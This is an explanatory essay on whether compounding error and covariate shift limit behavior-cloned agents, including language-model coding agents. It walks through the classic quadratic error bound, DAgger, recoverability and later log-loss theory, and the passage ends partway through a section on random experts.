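# Compounding errors and covariate shift: do they cap what behavior-cloned agents can do?

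## Behavior cloning and the question of drift over long tasks

Behavior cloning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded examples of someone else doing it. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from demonstrations without a reward signal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace imitation learning from a self-driving vehicle in 1988 through helicopter flight and robot manipulation to game-playing programs. They add that the same framework fits language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of recorded text.

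A behavior-cloned agent that copies its demonstrations well on average still makes small mistakes, and in a task with many steps, each action changes the situation the agent faces next. One mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where its training offers little guidance and further mistakes become more likely. The gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent reaches on its own is called *covariate shift*, and the resulting growth in total error is called *compounding error*. In the classic analysis, total error can grow with the square of the task's length. This has become a practical concern because AI agents now take on tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps and are commonly trained by imitation.

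### Policies, states and trajectories

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Given a *state*, meaning the situation at one moment, it returns an *action* or, more often, a probability for each possible action. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A thermostat, for example, follows a policy with two actions, heat on and heat off. Running a policy from the start of a task to its end produces a *trajectory*, the full record of states and actions. The *horizon*, written $H$, is the number of decisions in the trajectory.

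The *expert* is whatever produced the demonstrations, such as a person steering a robot by remote control, a scripted controller or a previously trained program (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The *student* is the model that learns to copy the expert. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, even one that does the task badly. They measure the student's error as the gap between the expert's expected score on the task and the student's, under a scoring rule that the student never observes.

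In behavior cloning, someone records an expert doing the task many times. The developer splits each recording into pairs of a state and the action the expert took in it, then trains the student to predict the action from the state, much as a classifier is trained to predict a label from a photograph. When the actions are discrete choices, the standard measure of error is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the student's parameters until the average loss is low.

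Behavior cloning turns control into prediction. Santana points out that breaking trajectories into pairs treats each pair as independent, although neighbouring pairs come from the same run. A student's action also helps determine its next state, whereas a classifier's guess about one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. *Per-step error* is how often the student departs from the expert on the expert's own states. A developer can measure it from recordings without letting the student act, but it doesn't measure how the student does in states that it brought about itself, which is what users care about. The first departure can come from too small a network, too few demonstrations, noise in the environment, or demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot.

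### A coding agent at turn 5

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a command line and a file editor. In each turn, the model writes some text, usually reasoning followed by a command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the output. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of a run that went wrong.

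Lauffer and colleagues further trained a student, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 trajectories from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Further training a pretrained model on example outputs is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and it is behavior cloning when the examples are an expert's agent trajectories. The student's task was to repair yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Users could tell yamllint to ignore certain files by writing a single string, but a list of patterns had no effect.

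The student began sensibly. It listed the Python files, searched them for "ignore" and then for the pattern-matching library, and at turn 4 opened config.py, where both searches had pointed. The bug was there, in a method that accepted only a string, but at turn 5 the student moved on to linter.py. It then paged through a third file and went back to linter.py, reading fifty lines at a time. It read config.py the same way, passing over the faulty lines, and returned to linter.py once more. By Lauffer and colleagues' count, it had still not found the bug after 29 turns.

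Opening linter.py was hardly absurd. Nobody recorded what the expert would have done at turn 5, and a careful engineer might have looked at the same file. But the run shows, somewhat surprisingly, that drift in an agent of this kind can happen in the transcript alone. The student had edited nothing, so the codebase was the same at turn 29 as at turn 1.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent's state as its whole interaction history: the task description, every earlier action and every reply from the environment. An action is one turn's output, including both reasoning and tool call. A run ends when the agent issues a finish command or uses up its budget of turns, and a verifier then marks it as a success or a failure, usually by running tests in software tasks. The state includes the full history partly because the agent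 never has the whole repository in view, so the record of what it has looked at substitutes for the parts it cannot see. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the running costs of coding agents, reports that each later round's input includes the full conversation unchanged, so whatever the model writes at turn 5 is still part of its input at turn 30.

Covariate shift can therefore arise both in the environment, when the agent breaks something, and in the agent's own accumulated text, as Lauffer and colleagues observe. During training, the student predicted each of Claude's actions from a history Claude had written. By turn 25 of the yamllint run, it was predicting from a history full of its own repeated file views. If Claude's trajectories contained few such passages, the student had few examples to learn from, and the most likely continuation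 of a long series of file views may have been another file view.

### Tokens or turns

The horizon is the number of decisions an agent makes, and a language model's decisions can be counted by token or by turn. The model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and each token is a choice. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, describes both conventions, in which a step is either a single token, with the state being the query plus all the text so far, or a complete response. The model has no contact with the environment between the tokens of one turn, so *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the whole turn as one large action.

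The training objective is the same either way. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_{t,j} \mid h_t, y_{t,<j})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at turn $t$ and $y_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of that turn. Adding up the log loss token by token or turn by turn gives the same total.

The horizon, on the other hand, depends greatly on the unit used to measure it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the median run on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from public code repositories, takes 39 to 42 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and 70 to 74 for a related model with 550 billion. The training set in *WorkBorne* (2026), which covers work with collections of documents and other files, averages 37.5 turns per trajectory.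 About a fifth of the trajectories run past 50 turns, and the longest has 353.

Trajectories contain far more decisions when each token counts as one. The code trajectories in *TrajLong* (2026) average about 82,600 tokens. The student learns to predict only 22.5% of these and uses the rest as context, so an average trajectory contains roughly 18,600 token-level decisions. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to large software systems, agents generate about 146,000 tokens per attempt.

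Steps don't convert to tokens at a fixed rate. Successful runs in the dataset of *ReCast* (2026) average 17.2 steps and about 5,600 tokens, or about 325 tokens a step. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where the model reasons at length before each move, 1,276 decisions used 2.37 million reasoning tokens, or nearly 1,860 each. At those rates, the length of a 50-turn task is 50 if measured in steps and roughly 16,000 to 93,000 if measured in tokens.

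An error rate and a horizon need to be measured in the same unit. In a 50-turn task with 400 tokens per turn, an agent that errs once per hundred turns will make 0.5 errors on average, while an agent that errs once per hundred tokens will make 200. Most of those 200 may be harmless, such as a different word in a comment or a different variable name. Counting by turn matches the points at which the environment can change. Counting by token also captures errors within a turn, where a wrong guess early in the reasoning becomes input to everything after it, before any command runs.

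A task can also differ in length from the recordings the student learned from. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, treat the two lengths separately. They cut off each training trajectory at a fixed token budget, between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, so the number of turns that fit varies by trajectory. A student trained with a small budget sees how experts begin tasks but rarely how they finish them.

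### What counts as imitation-only

An *imitation-only agent* is one whose weights come entirely from predicting recorded text or actions, with no reward-driven updates and no training on its own attempts. The line is less clear in real training recipes. Li and colleagues sort them by whose situations the training examples come from, whose actions serve as the labels, and how much weight each example gets. The table applies their scheme and extends it to filtered data and expert corrections.

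| Method | Source of the states | Source of the actions | Weight on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (SFT) | expert | expert | equal |
| Cloning on test-filtered trajectories | expert, successful runs only | expert | equal if the run passed, otherwise zero |
| Expert corrections | student first, then expert | expert | equal if the run passed, otherwise zero |
| DAgger | a mixture that shifts toward the student | expert | equal |
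| On-policy distillation | student | student | higher where the expert finds the action likelier than the student does |
| Reinforcement learning | student | student | by how much better the action was than expected |

Filtering the expert's trajectories by test results is the mildest departure from plain cloning. *WorkBorne* kept only runs that scored at least 8 out of 10, and one baseline in *SWE-Prime* (2026) trains on 32,161 trajectories that resolved their task. The student never receives a reward, but rewards determine which runs it copies, so the data contains information about outcomes. This still fits the definition of behavior cloning because the runs are the expert's and the student is trained to predict them. Training an agent on its own successful attempts does not, even if the loss function is identical.

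Expert corrections are harder to classify. Lauffer and colleagues let the student start a task, then hand the run to the expert at a random turn without telling it that another model wrote the history. In the yamllint run, Claude took over after the student got lost, then found the fault and repaired it. The student then trains only on the expert's part, so every label is an expert's action, but the history before those labels is the student's own, which plain cloning lacks. The same is true of DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the student acts, the expert labels the states the student reached, and the developer retrains the student on everything gathered so far. Both methods use *on-policy data*, meaning data from states the student itself reached, so both fall outside the definition. Reinforcement learning is clearly excluded, because it changes the weights according to the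 reward that the agent's own attempts earned.

Two complications remain. An experiment that starts from an instruction-tuned model inherits the effects of that model's earlier training, including any that used rewards. And if the expert learned its skill through reinforcement learning, a student that only copies the expert still benefits indirectly from those rewards.

### Two questions about drift

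Long tasks pose a special difficulty for an imitation-only agent if its total error grows faster than the length of the task. If error grows in proportion to length, a task twice as long produces about twice as much error. If it grows faster, an agent that looks nearly perfect on recorded states can still be useless on long tasks.

Even if error does grow faster than linearly with task length, that doesn't necessarily cap what the agent can do, because developers can also reduce the per-step error with more data or larger models. If total error grows with the square of the task's length, cutting the per-step error a hundredfold allows tasks ten times as long for the same total error. Under linear growth, the same cut would allow tasks a hundred times as long. Quadratic growth therefore slows progress, but it caps the agent only if something also stops the per-step error from falling.

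Some proposals for limiting the risks of AI would restrict reinforcement learning on agentic tasks but let developers train agents by imitation. These proposals rely on imitation-trained agents ceasing to improve at a tolerable level of capability. If drift does not impose such a ceiling, the restriction would slow the development of the most capable agents without capping their capabilities.

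## The classic result: error growing with the square of the horizon

The claim that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Syed and Schapire worked on the same problem at the same time in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, and their proof takes only a few lines.

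### Deriving the bound

Suppose that each step of a task carries a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every second a car spends off the road and 0 otherwise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps, $\pi^*$ for the expert, $\hat\pi$ for the student and $\epsilon$ for the per-step error. The expert always takes the same action in a given state. In this notation, the theorem as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it is

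$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon H^2$$

The derivation starts with a run by the expert and the chance $\epsilon_t$ that the student would have acted differently at step $t$. These chances average $\epsilon$ over the run's $H$ steps, so they add up to $\epsilon H$. The probability of at least one disagreement is no greater than this sum, so at most a fraction $\epsilon H$ of the expert's runs contain one. Until the first disagreement, the student and the expert take the same actions and meet the same states with the same probabilities. Therefore, at most a fraction $\epsilon H$ of the student's own runs ever leave the expert's path.

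The per-step error is measured only on the expert's states, so it doesn't limit how badly the student acts after leaving them. In the worst case, the student incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most $H$. If this happens in a fraction $\epsilon H$ of runs, it adds at most $\epsilon H^2$ to the expected loss. One factor of $H$ counts the steps at which the student can go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single mistake can affect.

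### A task that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the loss is this large, and Foster and colleagues note that it needs only three states. A task of the same kind has a start state and two further states, a road and a ditch, and no action leads out of either. Steering onto the road brings no penalty, then or later, while steering into the ditch brings a penalty of 1 immediately and 1 on every later step. The expert always picks the road. The student picks the ditch in a tenth of its runs and copies the expert perfectly everywhere else.

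With a horizon of 100, the student disagrees with the expert 0.1 times per run on average, so its per-step error is 0.001 and it would be 99.9% accurate on recorded states. But a tenth of its runs have a loss of 100, so the average loss is 10, which equals $0.001 \times 100^2$. At a horizon of 200, the same per-step error allows the student to choose the ditch in a fifth of its runs, each with a loss of 200, and the average loss rises to 40. Ross and colleagues give the student's loss in the 2010 example as $(1-\epsilon H)J(\pi^*) + \epsilon H^2$, which has the same form. The student does as well as the expert with probability $1-\epsilon H$, and otherwise has a loss of $H$.

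*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) shows the same result for tasks with no fixed end, where each reward counts slightly less than the one before. It uses an example with a start state and two states the agent can't leave. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the "effective horizon", which replaces $H$ and is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter.

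An older example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, is closer to text generation. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, and at test time it sees its own. The expected number of mistakes over a sequence of length $H$ is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The same formula results if each new error flips the sequence between right and wrong, so that a second error undoes the first. With an error rate of 0.001, a sequence of 100 items contains about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 for a model that always saw the correct previous item. With an error rate of 0.01, the average is about 29. As sequences get very long, the share of wrong items approaches half.

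### A clone that never returns

The ditch example puts all of the student's errors at the first step, where they do the most damage. A student that errs with the same probability at every step does less badly. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth with a student of this kind that gets completely lost after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the $H-t+1$ steps from there to the end. Adding up these losses gives the same total as adding up, step by step, the probability that the student has already gone wrong:

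$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the student spends about 37 of its 100 steps off course. Cutting the error rate to 0.001 reduces this to 4.9. If the task then doubles to 200 steps, the number rises to 18.8, nearly four times as many. The growth can't stay quadratic, because the student can't spend more than $H$ steps off course. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\epsilon H^2$.

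Now suppose a student that is off course has a 0.1 chance of getting back on each step. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the expected number of steps off course falls from 37 to about 8.4. The share of time the student spends off course settles at $0.01/(0.01+0.1)$, or about 9%. From then on, each extra step adds the same expected loss, so total loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

| Per-step error | Horizon | Bound $\epsilon H^2$ | Steps off course, never returning | Steps off course, 0.1 chance of return per step |
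|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 200 (all steps) | 114 | 17.4 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 1.9 |

The two students in each row have the same per-step error, but at a horizon of 200 one loses six to ten times as much as the other because they behave differently after a mistake.

### Cost per step against pass or fail

All of these figures add up a cost over the steps of a run. That suits driving, where ten seconds off the road are worse than one. It suits coding agents less well, because a verifier usually checks the result once, at the end. Most agent benchmarks score runs this way.

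If a run is judged only once, a student that leaves the path loses at most 1 instead of $H$, however early it leaves. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and the bound becomes $\epsilon H$. Foster and colleagues cover both cases with one formula. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the student falls short of the expert by at most about $R \times H \times \epsilon$. Setting $R = H$ gives the quadratic bound, and $R = 1$ gives the linear one.

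For a student that fails whenever it makes any mistake, the failure rate is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^H$$

which is about 63% at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ it is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18% for 200, so doubling the task roughly doubles the failure rate while failures are rare. The success rate itself shrinks exponentially with length. With one fatal mistake per hundred turns, a run of 40 turns would fail about a third of the time and a run of 70 turns about half the time, and median runs on SWE-bench have roughly those lengths.

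Recovery matters even more when only the final state counts. If the verifier passes any run that is on course at the last step, the student with a 0.1 chance of return fails about 9% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.01$, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 1,000. A coding agent can recover by repairing a file it broke, as long as it has turns left in its budget. Under pass/fail scoring, success can range from decaying exponentially with length to barely depending on it, and per-step error on recorded states doesn't determine where in that range an agent falls.

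### Recoverability

A student's skill at getting back on course is different from whether the task allows anyone to get back. *Recoverability* concerns the task. Ross and colleagues ask how much a single wrong action costs if the expert makes every decision after it. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ onward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then takes over. The recoverability parameter, which Foster and colleagues write as $\mu$, is the largest possible increase:

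$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\left[Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\right]$$

A small $\mu$ means that an expert could quickly repair any single mistake. In the yamllint run, opening linter.py at turn 5 would have taken an expert about one turn. In the ditch example $\mu$ equals $H$, because the expert can't get out of the ditch either. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database is in the same position.

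If $\mu$ is small, the student can do much better than the quadratic bound, provided that its error rate is low on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove this by replacing the student with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the run. Compare a run in which the student acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the expert takes over one step sooner. The two differ only in who acts at step $t$. The student disagrees with the expert there with some probability, and each disagreement adds at most $\mu$. After all $H$ replacements, the run belongs entirely to the expert, and the differences have added up to at most

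$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \epsilon'$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the student's error rate on its own states. If the student disagrees with the expert on 1% of the states it reaches, and no single mistake costs more than 5 steps, it loses at most 5 steps in a run of 100. The quadratic bound for a 1% error rate on the expert's states allows a loss of all 100.

Behavior cloning reduces $\epsilon$, the error on the expert's states, but doesn't directly reduce $\epsilon'$. A clone can therefore fail even on a forgiving task. It may be one easy step from the right path and never take that step, because no demonstration started from where it is. The yamllint run looks like an example, since the bug was as easy to fix at turn 29 as at turn 4.

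For pass/fail tasks, $\mu$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 if some single action can turn certain success into certain failure. The formula then gives $H\epsilon'$, the same rate as behavior cloning alone. Training on the student's states improves the worst-case guarantee for a pass/fail task only if a single wrong action, followed by expert actions, barely lowers the chance of success.

### DAgger

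Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to bring down the error rate on the student's own states. The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first student on those runs.
2. The student performs the task, and the developer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the data gathered so far, trains a new student on the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

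At the end, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation. The expert can optionally control some steps while the student gathers data. The first students are poor and may spend most of their time in states a better student would never visit, so some expert control keeps the recorded states useful. The expert's share of control must shrink toward zero over the rounds, and in the simplest version it drops to zero after the first round.

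The analysis treats the rounds as a game of online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy, suffers a loss on fresh data and then adjusts. Retraining on the whole accumulated set is a strategy whose average loss, under suitable conditions on the loss function, approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$, at least one of the students satisfies

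$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over the states from all $N$ rounds and $O(1)$ stands for a term that doesn't grow with the horizon. For bounded $\mu$, the loss is linear in $H$.

In the worst case, $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and the guarantee becomes quadratic again, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) and Foster and colleagues both observe. The error $\epsilon_N$ is also measured on a wider set of states than the demonstrations cover, including those that early students reached through their mistakes, and a small model may not fit the expert's behavior on all of them. The bound above also assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds required by the proof grows with the square of the horizon, though Ross and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis would bring this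 close to linear.

DAgger's heaviest demand is on the expert, who must say what to do in situations the student created. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider this impractical in many settings. A person labelling a driving run has to give steering commands at speed without feeling their effect, because the car doesn't follow them. The expert also has to remain available throughout training, while behavior cloning needs only a finished set of recordings. A stronger language model can act as the expert for a weaker one, which removes much of the burden on people, but it must still know what to do in the student's states. If the student has corrupted its workspace beyond repair, the expert has no good action to recommend.

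### Three regimes of covariate shift

The quadratic bound seems at odds with how often cloning works well. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the model, not a shortage of data.

In what they call the easy regime, the problem is *realizable*, meaning some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. With enough demonstrations, the per-step error goes to zero, so its product with $H^2$ does too. The remedy is to collect more data and use a flexible enough model.

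In their hard regime, the problem is *misspecified*, meaning the student can't represent the expert exactly, so some per-step error remains however much data it sees. The student can also reach states the expert never visits, so the demonstrations don't show it how to act after a mistake. Quadratic growth in error is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the student can query the expert.

Between these lies the "Goldilocks" regime, which Spencer and colleagues suspect is common in practice. The student is still misspecified, but the expert visits every state now and then, perhaps because human demonstrators make small mistakes and correct them. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the student visits a state and how often the expert does. The student's error rate on its own states is then at most $C$ times its error rate on the expert's, and each error costs at most $\mu$. This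 gives a loss of no more than

$$\min(C\mu\epsilon H,\ \epsilon H^2)$$

With $C = 5$, $\mu = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound alone. Once $C\mu$ reaches $H$, the coverage no longer improves the bound. The formula also implies that perfect demonstrations can be worse training data than slightly imperfect ones, because an expert that never drifts off course doesn't show how to recover.

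In this regime, a developer with a simulator can do better without asking the expert again. Spencer and colleagues propose running the student in simulation to estimate how often it visits each state, then weighting the demonstrations to match. If the student reaches a recorded state ten times as often as the expert does, that state counts ten times as much in training. If the estimates are accurate, the factor $C$ disappears from the bound. The states and labels still come from the expert, but the weights depend on the student's runs, so this is no longer pure cloning.

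Misspecification and poor coverage can reinforce each other, as Spencer and colleagues show with a car approaching a traffic light. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. If the driver switches between brake and throttle once in 100 steps, a student that repeats the previous action disagrees with the driver on only 1% of recorded states, but those are the moments that matter. When the student controls the car, it keeps braking after it first brakes and never moves again. The repeated file views in the yamllint run look similar, though one transcript isn't enough to establish that the student had learned this kind of shortcut.

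### Why the bound is a poor forecast

The quadratic bound holds for every task, cost function and student with a given per-step error, so it must cover the worst combination of these. The loss comes near the bound only if mistakes happen early, the student never recovers from them, and every remaining step incurs the maximum cost. At low error rates, relaxing only the first condition roughly halves the loss, from 10 steps to 4.9 in the example above.

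A student can also disagree with the expert without performing worse. Syed and Schapire give the example of an expert that chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state, and a student that always takes the same one. The student disagrees with the expert half the time but performs just as well. Syed and Schapire prove that even when the expert acts at random, the student loses at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}H^2$ if each step is worth at most 1. If the expert is close to optimal, they get a bound of $4\epsilon H^3$ plus the expert's own shortfall. The first term shrinks in proportion to the error rate rather than its square root, but it grows faster with the horizon.

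The 2010 argument also doesn't address how much data a student needs. As *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out, the argument starts from a given error rate and doesn't include the number of demonstrations. In Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning matches the expert perfectly after one trajectory. The example shows how much a student with error $\epsilon$ could lose, but not that a sensible student would have that error.

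Rajaraman and colleagues closed this gap with a harder construction. They prove that for any learning method given $N$ demonstrations, there is some task with $|S|$ states on which the loss is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$. If the horizon doubles, keeping this bound the same takes four times as many demonstrations. The result also covers learners that query the expert as DAgger does, because the learner can't recover from mistakes in these tasks. But it assumes that the expert's choice in one state gives no information about its choice in any other, so the learner can't know what to do in states it hasn't seen. A model that generalizes from one codebase to another is in a much better position, and later theory concentrates on states that share structure.

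Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 expert trajectories in each of seven standard simulated control benchmarks. In five of the seven, the clone's average score lay within the expert's margin of variation. On a two-legged walker it fell slightly below that margin, at 5,349 against 5,496 ± 89. The widest gap was on a four-legged walker, at 3,353 against 4,186, but the expert's scores also varied most there. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy to reveal compounding error, since the expert was realizable in all of them. The results are therefore good evidence that the worst case isn't typical, but weak evidence about self-driving and other settings where engineers have repeatedly seen feedback loops.

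Compounding also depends on how strongly a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Ross and colleagues tested cloning on handwritten words, with a model that read each letter from its image and from its own guess at the previous letter. DAgger did only slightly better than cloning, with 85.5% accuracy per letter against 83.6%. Only 26 of the model's 154 inputs came from its earlier guess, so a wrong letter had little effect on its next guess. When a language-model agent is deep into a long task, most of its input is a record of its own actions and their results, so an early mistake can influence later ones far more.

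## Later theory: when the extra horizon factor disappears and when it returns

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that plain cloning of a deterministic expert matches their lower bound, with a loss of at most order $|S|H^2/N$ for $N$ demonstrations. The clone makes mistakes only in states missing from the demonstrations, so its per-step error is at most about $|S|/N$, and the classic bound multiplies that error by $H^2$. Cloning is therefore the best method available without interaction in their setting. For an expert that sometimes acts at random, cloning with log loss reaches the same rate apart from a factor of $\log N$. If the expert is deterministic, a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can do somewhat better, with a loss that grows no faster than $H^{3/2}$.

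Their expert may follow a different rule at every step. In a 50-step task, the student must then learn 50 separate tables of states and actions, and nothing it learns about step 3 helps at step 4. Neural networks usually use one set of weights to choose the action at every step, so a 50-step demonstration supplies 50 examples of the same policy. Foster and colleagues found that, for students of this kind, the extra factor of $H$ disappears if the student trains with log loss and can represent the expert exactly.

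### Log loss as an estimate of whole runs

Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a complete run $\tau$ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm splits in two:

$$\log P^{\pi}(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + \log P_{\text{env}}(\tau)$$

The environment's part of a run's probability is the same for every policy, so the student with the lowest log loss is the one that assigns the highest probability to the complete recorded runs. This is maximum likelihood estimation, with each demonstration counting as one independent sample, however many steps it has.

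In the ditch example, the student steers into the ditch in a tenth of its runs, so it gives each recorded run a probability of 0.9. A student that always picks the road gives each one a probability of 1. After 100 demonstrations, the first student's likelihood is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1/38,000 of the second's, so minimizing log loss rules it out. This ratio is the same whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

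Foster and colleagues measure how far the student's runs are from the expert's with the *squared Hellinger distance*:

$$D^2 = \sum_{\tau} \left( \sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)} - \sqrt{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)} \right)^2$$

The squared distance is 0 if the student and the expert produce every run with the same probability, and 2 if they have no run in common. If the student does something the expert never does in a tenth of its runs, and otherwise behaves like the expert, the squared distance is about 0.1. Small changes in how often the student takes the expert's routes add much less. If the expert splits its runs 50/50 between two routes and the student splits them 55/45, the squared distance is only 0.0025.

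Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the student could end up with, and $|\Pi|$ their number. If the expert's policy is in the set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the demonstrations,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon can affect this bound only through the size of $\Pi$. For a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 14 if the policy uses the same table at every step, and about 693 if it uses a separate table for each step.

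### The symmetry step

A small distance between runs still has to imply a small loss of reward. Write $\Delta$ for the student's shortfall, the expert's expected total reward minus the student's, with $R$ again the most that a run can earn. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \le 4R \cdot D^2$$

The proof relies on the probability that the expert and the student ever disagree during a run. When the expert chooses the actions and the student is asked at each state what it would have done, the shortfall is at most $R$ times the probability of at least one disagreement, as in the classic derivation. The Hellinger distance bounds the probability of a disagreement when the student chooses the actions and the expert is asked instead. These two probabilities seem different because the student may reach states the expert never visits, which is the usual objection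 to behavior cloning.

They are in fact equal. Whoever steers, the chance of agreeing throughout is

$$\sum_{\tau} P_{\text{env}}(\tau) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)\, \hat\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

and swapping the two policies only reorders the factors. The proof can therefore move from the student's states to the expert's without paying a factor of $H$.

The theorem counts the full reward $R$ as lost in any run that contains a disagreement, which is as pessimistic as the ditch example, so it does not imply that the student recovers from its mistakes. It improves on the classic result by limiting how many runs contain a disagreement. A per-step error of 0.001 over 100 steps could come from a student that makes one error in a tenth of its runs or from one that errs at every step in one run out of a thousand. The classic bound has to allow for the first case, which is worse, while log loss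 over whole runs distinguishes the two.

Combining the two bounds gives a shortfall of at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. With a million candidate policies, 2,000 demonstrations, a pass/fail reward and $\delta = 0.05$, the student's success rate is at most 7 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000.

Counting mistakes instead of using log loss gives a bound of the same form, provided that the student fits every recorded action perfectly. Any remaining training error is multiplied by $H$ again. With log loss, remaining error adds to the shortfall without that factor, as long as it is measured over whole runs.

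### How many demonstrations each case needs

The table shows how the number of demonstrations must grow to hold the student's shortfall to a fixed amount, according to Foster and colleagues' bounds.

| Expert and student | Total reward capped, as in pass/fail tasks | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, weights shared across steps | no growth with $H$ | $H$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | $H$ | $H^2$ |
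| Random expert, weights shared across steps | no growth with $H$ | $H^2$ |
| Random expert, shared weights, no single action matters much | no growth with $H$ | $H$ |

Much of the growth in the right-hand column comes from holding the shortfall to a fixed number of steps. A one-step shortfall is 10% of a 10-step run but 0.1% of a 1,000-step run, so the standard is stricter for longer tasks. If the aim is instead to stay within a fixed percentage of the expert, each entry on the right loses at least one factor of $H$, and the entries for shared weights lose all their factors of $H$.

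The same analysis shows a limit on what on-policy data can add. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any learner, even one that queries the expert, loses an amount of order $H/N$ when reward accrues at each step. This happens even though no single mistake loses more than one step's reward. DAgger keeps its advantage if each step has its own policy, because the reward lost to one mistake, $\mu$, then replaces $R$ in the bound. If the steps share weights, DAgger can't beat cloning on every task.

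DAgger can still outperform cloning on particular problems for reasons unrelated to task length. In one two-step example, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, and its second move corrects for whatever the first one was. Cloning must learn the pattern, which takes more demonstrations the more complex the pattern is. DAgger can ignore the pattern and learn only the correction, which takes a handful of episodes. A coding agent may be in a similar position if an expert explores a repository in many different orders but always repairs the bug in much the same way.

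### Experts that act at random

A language model usually samples its output, so the expert is random. For this case Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, whose main term is

$$\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 D^2}$$

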